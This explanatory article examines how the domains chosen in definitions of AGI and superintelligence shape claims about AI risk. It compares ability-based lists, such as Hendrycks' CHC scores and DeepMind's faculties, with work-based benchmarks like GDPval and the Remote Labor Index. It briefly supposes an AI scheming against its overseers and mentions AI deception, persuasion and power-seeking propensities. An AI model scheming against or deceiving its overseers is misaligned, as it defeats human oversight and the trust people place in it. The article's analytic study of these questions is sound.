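# How the choice of domains in capability definitions shapes claims about AI risk

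## What a capability definition contains and how risk claims depend on it

A capability definition states what an artificial intelligence (AI) system must be able to do to count as having reached some milestone. The best-known milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Developers and regulators also define narrower milestones, such as the ability to meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and attach safety measures to them. Companies, governments and researchers often mean different things by these terms when they argue about how dangerous AI is or will become. Much of the difference comes from which areas of ability each definition covers.

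### The parts of a definition

Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This phrase contains all four parts of a capability definition. The domain list, the set of areas in which a system is judged, is economically valuable work. The comparison group is humans, without further detail. The pass level is "outperform". The aggregation rule, which combines results from separate domains into one verdict, is "most", so a system can fail at some kinds of work and still count as AGI.

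Changing any one part of a definition changes the milestone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compare several definitions, two of which differ mainly in the comparison group. High-level machine intelligence, a term from expert surveys, is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. "Top human-Expert Dominating AI" has to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could equal the typical accountant years before it equalled the best one. The pass level is also easy to change without noticing. Sarma and colleagues paraphrase OpenAI's definition as work "at or above human level", which is a lower bar than OpenAI's requirement that AI outperform humans. Their paraphrase also omits the requirement of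 autonomy.

The aggregation rule matters most when a system's scores are uneven across domains, a pattern researchers call a jagged profile. Current AI systems have this pattern. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth, and the pass mark is 80. It passes under a rule that averages the scores, with 86.5, but fails under a rule that takes the lowest score, with 10.

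Domain lists contain three kinds of entry. An ability domain is a mental ability, such as memory. A work domain is a kind of work, such as accounting. A harm domain is a kind of harm that a capability could cause, such as biological weapons. The same skill can fall under all three. Writing a convincing letter, for example, draws on social understanding, earns money in marketing, and could help a fraudster. A weakness, however, may affect results on only some lists. A system with poor long-term memory scores lower on a list of abilities and probably fails at some jobs, but its score on a list of harms might not change if the dangerous task is short.

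Some milestones have no explicit domain list. Sarma and colleagues describe "transformative AI", which the analyst Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other milestones are thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a system. Computation is easier to observe than ability, but systems trained with the same amount can differ considerably in ability, so such a threshold is at best a proxy for a capability definition.

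### Where the terms came from

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included managing a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems did not need to be conscious or to have any competence that the application did not require. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission matters because Gubrud's argument about danger depended on those words. He argued that if machines can do all the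 brain work in arms production and in war, rival powers of similar strength will feel pressure to build up their arsenals first and to strike first.

The term AGI spread by another route. Burnell and colleagues, including the AI researcher Shane Legg, write that Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates this to "2002 or so". By his account, the book's provisional title was "Real AI", Legg suggested the replacement by email, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book defined AGI loosely, requiring some self-understanding and self-control and the ability to solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", with no human comparison group.

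In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) around the turn of the century because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had expected a machine that would both read Shakespeare and grease a car. As machines kept struggling to handle objects, Mitchell says, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and narrowed their domains to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

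OpenAI's wording dates from 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted it that April. It does not exclude physical work, so a plumber's job presumably counts, although a system that couldn't do that job could still do "most" of the others.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. An entity can therefore be more powerful than any person without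 meeting the definition. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* changed the definition to an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This version names no fields, makes the comparison with humans rather than the best human brains, and does not specify whose interest determines which domains count.

| Definition | Domain list | Comparison group | Pass level | Aggregation rule |
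|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, AGI | Industrial and military operations that need a human intelligence | The human brain | Rival or surpass it; usable in its place | Essentially any phase |
| OpenAI, AGI | Economically valuable work | Humans | Outperform | Most |
| Bostrom in 1998, superintelligence | Fields, including wisdom and social skills | The best human brains | Much smarter | Practically every field |
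| The 2014 book, superintelligence | Cognitive domains of interest | Humans | Greatly exceed | Virtually all |

The US government now officially uses "super intelligence" without a capability threshold. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Under the order's usage, a spam filter is super intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Existing legal definitions remained in place for the time being, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* In December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the term was still causing confusion and that AI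 developers typically use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

### From a list to a claim about risk

A domain list enters a risk claim in three steps. First, someone defines a milestone using a list of domains. Next, someone scores an existing system, or a hypothetical future one, against that list. Finally, a forecast, an argument about danger or a rule refers to the milestone by name, usually without repeating the list.

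The OpenAI charter contains an example of the whole sequence. It defines AGI by paid work. It then commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, the charter adds, might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To apply the rule, OpenAI would have to forecast when another developer's system will outperform people at most economically valuable work. A rival on the verge of automating office jobs could set it off. A rival whose system was dangerously good at designing pathogens, and poor at most jobs, would not. (Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but includes neither a definition of AGI nor the promise to stop competing.)

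The same AI system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, passes that test. But Sarma and colleagues cite a score of only 27 percent for GPT-4, and 57 percent for the later GPT-5, on a list of ten mental abilities that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, with a well-educated adult as the standard. ChatGPT's rating falls between these two results on a scale of levels that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. Scientific American reports that it qualified as "emerging AGI", which means it was equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human across a wide range of nonphysical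 tasks.

These verdicts all describe the same model, GPT-4. Someone who expects catastrophe soon after AGI would conclude from the 2023 essay that the dangerous period had begun, and from the 27 percent that it was some way off. Neither conclusion shows whether GPT-4 could help a criminal break into a computer network, which would take a test of its hacking ability.

Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities, including those in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion, may come before AGI, however it is defined. If they are right, the claim that AGI is decades away is no reason to think that AI-assisted attacks are too. That inference would hold only if every serious attack required every capability in the definition. Other risk claims do depend on breadth, such as the prediction that AI will take over most jobs and the fear that a system could run an economy or an army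 without people.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of definition changes what officials and experts advise. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. Because both factors varied, the result does not isolate the effect of the definition. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because a more demanding definition usually means a later date for AGI.

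### What a system can do and what it tends to do

All of the definitions above concern capability, which is what a system can do. A propensity is what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues leave propensities out of their list of ten mental faculties, but say that propensities such as willingness to take risks and alignment with human values are important in determining how a system behaves in use. A system may have a dangerous skill but never use it unprompted, or have a bad tendency but be too weak to do much harm.

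Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. In a standard model from psychological testing, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. A tendency works differently, since both too little and too much of it can spoil the result. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

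P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band that suits the task, and A is a scaling factor that makes the peak equal 1. As u goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula reduces to the capability formula.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system takes the 1 percent chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate these averages correctly.

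The researchers used instructions to push language models from six families towards one extreme or the other of four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Tendencies estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either alone. These results support the distinction between capability and propensity, but the tendencies tested are quite different from those that worry safety researchers most. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the method to 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism. So far they have checked only the test questions and have not yet used the battery to estimate any system's propensities. An AI model that rated the questions gave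 exactly the intended band for 30.5 percent of them and came within one level at both edges for 83.2 percent.

The distinction between capability and propensity affects risk claims in two ways. First, a test score can mix the two. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having a capability from successfully showing it. A model that habitually refuses questions about pathogens may score badly on a biology test while knowing the answers, and anyone who reads that score as a lack of ability will underrate the danger if a user finds a way around the refusals. Second, a high score in a harm domain establishes only that a system could do the harm. That may be most of what a claim about misuse needs, because a malicious person supplies the intention. A claim that an AI system will act against people on its own account also needs evidence about propensity, which no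 list of capability domains can provide.

### Five views on how to draw the list

Some researchers, including Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues, take their list of domains from psychology and ask whether a system has the mental abilities that people have. Others, as in the OpenAI charter, base the list on paid work and ask which jobs or tasks a system can do. A third group would list only dangerous capabilities, because a system can be a threat long before it is general. This view shapes the safety frameworks of several leading AI companies. Others think the danger depends on a few fields that grant power, and that weakness elsewhere hardly matters. The automation of AI research is a common candidate for such a field. Still others argue that no list of domains is neutral, because whoever draws it up has to judge what counts. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan makes a similar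 objection to intelligence tests, which he considers snapshots of current cultural values and conditions.

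## The view that the list should follow human cognition

People are the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study, so a list of human mental abilities is a natural starting point for a definition of AGI. Psychologists have spent more than a century identifying those abilities and designing tests that distinguish them. Using their existing theory also fixes the domains before anyone tests a system, so nobody can drop the ones in which it does badly without openly revising the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates the approach highly for this reason.

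Supporters also argue that testing abilities one at a time exposes weaknesses that ordinary tasks hide. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a language model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts a task. This takes a lot of computation and fails when a job lasts days or weeks. The paper warns that anyone who mistakes this workaround for memory may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

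### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues take their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they consider the best-validated model of human intelligence. It grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities behind people's scores on many tests. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. He explained the pattern by a single general ability, *g*. In its simplest form, the model for person i on test j is

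z_ij = a_j g_i + e_ij,

where z is the person's standardised score, g is their general ability, a is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on g), and e is everything specific to the test, plus chance. The model predicts that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation should be 0.56. Suppose that both tests involve rotating shapes in one's head and that the actual correlation is 0.75. General ability cannot account for the excess, so the analyst infers a narrower ability that the two tests share.

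John Carroll surveyed the factor-analytic studies and in 1993 arranged their results in three layers. The general factor, g, is at the top. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The bottom layer contains many narrow abilities, such as memory span. By the 2000s, test designers had moved towards this scheme for almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human scores, and that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

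These findings do not prove that g exists in the brain. Tests might correlate because each draws on an overlapping sample of many small mental processes, as Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. Krakauer therefore separates the well-established statistical regularity from the disputed claim that a single capacity causes it. A list of AI abilities built on CHC theory uses the lower two layers, so it depends on the broad abilities being sensible divisions but not on g being real.

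### Ten abilities at 10 percent each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of an "AGI score", and a score of 100 percent means AGI. They applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
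| General knowledge | Commonsense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a manual, writing an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling last week's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
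| Visual processing | Describing images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition consists of descriptions of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. In science, a top mark on the American Advanced Placement exams in one subject, such as biology, earns 1 point, and top marks in two subjects earn the maximum of 2. For induction, the researchers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern, and give them once as images and once in words. On each version, a system earns no points below the human median, 1 point from the median upwards, and 2 points from the 90th percentile. For long-term memory storage, a user might ask the system to summarise the ending of a draft they showed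 it the day before.

Evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, and can reword questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. This makes the score harder to game than one from a public benchmark, but also partly dependent on the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give the same system different totals.

They weighted the abilities equally because they do not know which matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to weight it more heavily, but they doubt that the same correlation necessarily holds for AI systems.

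A third of the 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Long-term memory storage did not improve, because neither model could keep learning after training. These totals are now out of date, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues maintain for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, has used the list to judge how much work remains. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the gaps in GPT-5's profile and concluded that ordinary research and engineering would probably close all but one. On a test of spatial memory, for example, OpenAI's models had improved from 38.8 percent to 59.7 percent in little more than a year, though they were still below the human average. Only long-term memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough, about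 as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

### Small weights and missing entries

Within the ten abilities, theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) counts for 2 percent of the total. Planning counts for 1 percent, as much as moving a mouse pointer quickly or spotting a wrong note in a tune. Persuasion, negotiation and deception have no entry. Neither does moral judgment, although earning the 2 percent for commonsense requires a score above 80 percent on a benchmark of everyday moral judgments.

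A system with no theory of mind and no ability to plan could therefore score 97 percent. It would not count as AGI, which requires 100 percent, but it would pass the 95 percent mark in Khoja's forecast. In practice, such a system would probably lose points elsewhere too, since following a film or predicting what will make people angry also takes some grasp of other minds. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities overlap. The example is hypothetical, since GPT-5 already had full marks for both skills. It matters for risk claims because an AI that schemed against its overseers would need to plan and to keep track of what they knew, and the total score barely reflects whether a system can do either.

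Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the charge that they neglect social intelligence by saying that they have spread it across several abilities. Understanding other people's feelings falls under commonsense, recognising facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. This answers part of the objection, but all three are ways of understanding people, and none requires a system to change someone's mind or negotiate a good deal. A few tasks come close to requiring this. Writing an essay for or against remote work counts towards the writing score, and listing ways to get a reluctant child to school counts towards the score for producing ideas. But the essay is marked on clarity and organisation, whether or not it would convince anyone.

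The researchers leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of a robot's motors and sensors. They also leave the question of economic value to others. A system with no body and no commercial use could in principle score 100 percent.

They also do not offer the score as a measure of danger. They define several other types of AI separately, including "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could run complex attacks on power grids or financial systems. Like Sarma and colleagues, they expect that such systems may arrive before AGI, so a low AGI score is not evidence that a system is safe. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores because the total can mislead: a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of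 amnesia.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with the pass level and added the domains later. They rated systems separately for performance and generality. Above the "emerging" level that ChatGPT reached, a "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches at least the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches at least the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They did not settle which tests would show that a system had reached a given level across domains.

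Burnell and colleagues proposed a way to do that in March 2026. They draw on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing, and they argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare systems with people rigorously enough. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
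- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several basic faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet demonstrated the link between each faculty and practical performance.

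Their evaluation has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, evaluators calculate the share of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and plot the ten percentiles as a profile instead of combining them into a single score. If a system beat 90 percent of people at reasoning and 20 percent at learning, the profile would show both figures.

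This method has not yet produced results. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 describe hypothetical systems. The researchers also found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they list social skills by name. Their social cognition faculty includes cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, and they note that the last two might count as harmful capabilities in some contexts. A higher percentile is therefore not always desirable, since a developer that improved its system in every faculty would also make it better at deceiving people. Social cognition also includes the ability to recognise social norms and act on them, but alignment with human values is outside the ten faculties because it is a propensity.

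| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the list | CHC theory | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science |
| Domains | Ten broad abilities | Eight basic and two composite faculties |
| Comparison group | A well-educated adult | A sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Result | A score out of 100 percent, with a profile | Ten percentiles, no total |
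| Planning | 1 percent of the total | Part of executive functions |
| Theory of mind | 2 percent of the total | Part of social cognition |
| Persuasion, negotiation, deception | No entry | Named under social cognition |
| Moral judgment and values | One benchmark within commonsense | Values treated as a propensity |
| Physical skill | Excluded | Motor control included under generation |
| Speed | One of the ten abilities | Measured separately, since it also depends on hardware |
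| Systems scored | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None in the original paper |

The two groups also differ on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search and other aids for many tests, because a model that looks up a fact has not remembered it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit that a history test then becomes a test of searching. Testing without tools shows more clearly what the model can do by itself, but testing with tools is more relevant to a claim about what a criminal could do with a product, since the criminal would have the tools too.

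Both standards are higher than they sound. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to definitions that present AGI as a human-level milestone but require abilities that few people have. Its main target is the requirement that AGI equal the best person in every field, which neither group sets. Still, under the rules of Hendrycks and colleagues, nine in ten people would lose points on Raven's matrices alone. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 percent describes a highly proficient person, not simply someone with a degree.

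One of Burnell and colleagues' hypothetical systems beats the median in all ten faculties, which is also harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would. A commenter on the essay defended the demanding definitions by arguing that the dangers people associate with AGI come from abilities most humans lack. This is a reason to set a high pass level for claims about danger, but it does not show that a typical person would reach that level.

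### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

When a person repeats a long string of digits, a psychologist can draw conclusions about their memory in daily life, because decades of research on people support the connection. Nobody has done the equivalent work for language models. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates four uses of CHC theory in AI evaluation, because evidence for one use does not carry over to the next. The theory can help evaluators choose a varied set of tests, summarise how scores rise and fall together, interpret the scores as real capacities, or predict behaviour outside the test.

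Research on correlations between machines' test scores gives the theory only partial support. Reynolds cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, the top layer of the human hierarchy. But the four group factors beneath it did not form an interpretable pattern, so the study did not reproduce the middle layer, from which the ability lists take their domains.

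The general factor may not be stable either. Krakauer compared models from different periods on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one component explained 92 percent of the variation. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, after reasoning models arrived, one component explained 64 percent. Such a small group is at most weak evidence of a fall, and the figure stayed above 90 percent when Krakauer pooled all the models. Part of that high figure comes from progress over time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. On a set of five benchmarks, removing the time trend lowered the share from 90 to 77 percent.

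These figures help show how much the choice of domains matters. If one factor explained nearly all the differences between systems, any broad list would rank them in much the same order, and leaving out persuasion or planning would change little. As the factor weakens, the ranking depends more on which domains the list includes.

Krakauer also found groupings that cut across the human categories. After he removed the general component from the five benchmarks, scores on competition mathematics correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions, while scores on school arithmetic problems correlated with scores on programming. Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics under one ability. Krakauer's negative correlations between the groups are weaker evidence than they appear, because removing a general component on which five benchmarks depend about equally is enough to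 push the average remaining correlation to about −0.25, and he found −0.24. This effect less easily explains the positive correlations within the groups, but they come from only 19 models.

Reynolds also reports a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and by their behavior on matching tasks. The two rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Sexism and racism are propensities, so the finding casts more doubt on personality tests for AI than on tests of memory or mathematics.

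Defenders of the ability lists can reasonably reply by claiming less. Burnell and colleagues say that they measure what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. Hendrycks and colleagues treat Raven's matrices as a test of abstract reasoning, not as a proxy for a machine's overall intelligence. On this reading, CHC theory serves as a checklist that keeps evaluators from testing only what models are good at. A zero for long-term memory storage is still informative, because it shows that the system failed to recall what it was told the day before. But defenders who reply this way can no longer infer general ability from a high score. As Reynolds argues, a system that passes tests in law, mathematics and programming may be generally capable, or it may be good at short, self-contained problems like those in its training data. Evaluators could not distinguish these possibilities by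 adding more domains of the same kind.

### Abilities that people lack

A list modelled on people can also leave out abilities that only machines have, a limitation that Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. AI systems can already take in laser-based distance measurements and generate images directly, and the researchers are certain that systems will develop further abilities that do not fit the ten faculties. They already include one such ability, the direct perception of text, which people can only take in through sight, touch or hearing. They call the list a starting point and expect later versions to add more.

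Adding entries to the list would not solve every problem, because some differences that matter for risk are not abilities in the psychological sense. Reynolds points out that one AI component can be copied at high volume and built into many applications, so a single fault recurs in all of them. A profile of the component's abilities does not change with the number of copies running.

Human comparison groups also put a ceiling on the results. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, so a later system that proved major new theorems would score no higher. Burnell and colleagues' percentiles stop at the best person in the sample. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the ceiling because they set out to define human-level AI, and they define superintelligence separately. The ceiling is sensible for judging whether a machine could stand in for a person, but a claim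 that AI could overpower people depends on how far above the ceiling a system is, and in which domains.

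## The view that the list should follow paid work

Supporters of a list based on paid work would test directly whether a system could do someone's job, which a profile of mental abilities does not show. Employers pay for a task because somebody wants the result, so wages give an outside measure of which tasks matter. Hendrycks and colleagues had no such measure for their ten abilities.

Using official statistics also reduces the influence of the researchers' own tastes. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database divides hundreds of occupations into tasks and rates how often workers do each one and how important it is. A test designer can sample tasks from it, much as a pollster samples voters from an electoral register.

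Above all, a list of jobs bears directly on two common risk claims, that AI will put large numbers of people out of work and that whoever controls it could run a company or a state with hardly any employees. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue that testing AI on real work gives earlier warning than figures on adoption or economic growth, because technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy. Sarma and colleagues also use a work-based definition of AGI as their main one, noting that it emphasises measurable performance rather than whether a system pursues goals of its own.

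### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built their benchmark from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay among those that were mostly digital. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if the model GPT-4o labeled at least 60 percent of its tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by frequency, importance and relevance. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

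Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer from a spreadsheet of prices. Other experts in the same occupation ranked the results without being told which came from a person, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because the output of Grok, an xAI model, occasionally included its name.

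The best model in the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026. A newer ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These ratings come from comparing models with one another, so they do not measure how often a model matches a human expert.

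Pay determines which occupations enter GDPval, but not how much each one counts. Concierges earn $1.8 billion a year in total, and general and operations managers earn $477 billion, yet both occupations supply the same number of tasks.

A high win rate also saves less labour than one might expect. Suppose an expert tries the model first, reviews its work, and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues give the expected time as

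T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the time the expert spends reviewing, H is the time the expert would need alone, and w is the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, but it won only 39 percent of the time, so the whole procedure was just 1.12 times faster than working without it. At these averages, a model that wins less than about 28 percent of the time slows the expert down.

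### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), whose senior authors include Hendrycks, draws mostly on projects that freelancers had already completed. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They removed categories that require physical work, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also removed work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser. They then paid freelancers for samples of past work in the 43 remaining categories, and after further checks kept 240 projects from 23 categories. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis.

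Three evaluators judge whether each AI result meets the client's brief at least as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Domain list | 44 mostly digital occupations | 23 categories of freelance computer work |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
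| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Pass level | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | As good as the professional's, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best first result | 47.6 percent (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5 percent (Manus) |
| Best later result | 74 percent (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 41.3 percent (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

In late 2025, the first results of the two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other and gave careful evidence for opposite views of how close AI was to doing paid computer work. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The projects in the index take longer, and most require images, video or 3D models, while GDPval consists largely of research and writing.

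Scores on the index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of 41.3 percent for its successor, Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent in the same comparison. Part of the early rise came from changes to the test setup. The first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software, whereas Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4 percent even after evaluators extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably account for much of the increase.

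Adding up the value of completed projects also gives a different result from counting them. In the first round, the AI agent Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2 percent of the value, about half of Manus's automation rate.

### Work that the samples leave out

Both benchmarks exclude physical work. GDPval includes registered nurses, for example, but tests only the part of their job that they do at a computer, so a model could match every nurse in the sample without being able to turn a patient over in bed.

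A list that leaves out physical tasks omits a large share of paid work. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, and the tasks they can perform take up 34 percent of working hours. If the three-quarters is also a share of hours, physical tasks fill about 45 percent of American working time. In most cases, however, robots can do the work only in limited settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that robots struggle in unstructured environments and that self-driving cars are a notable exception.

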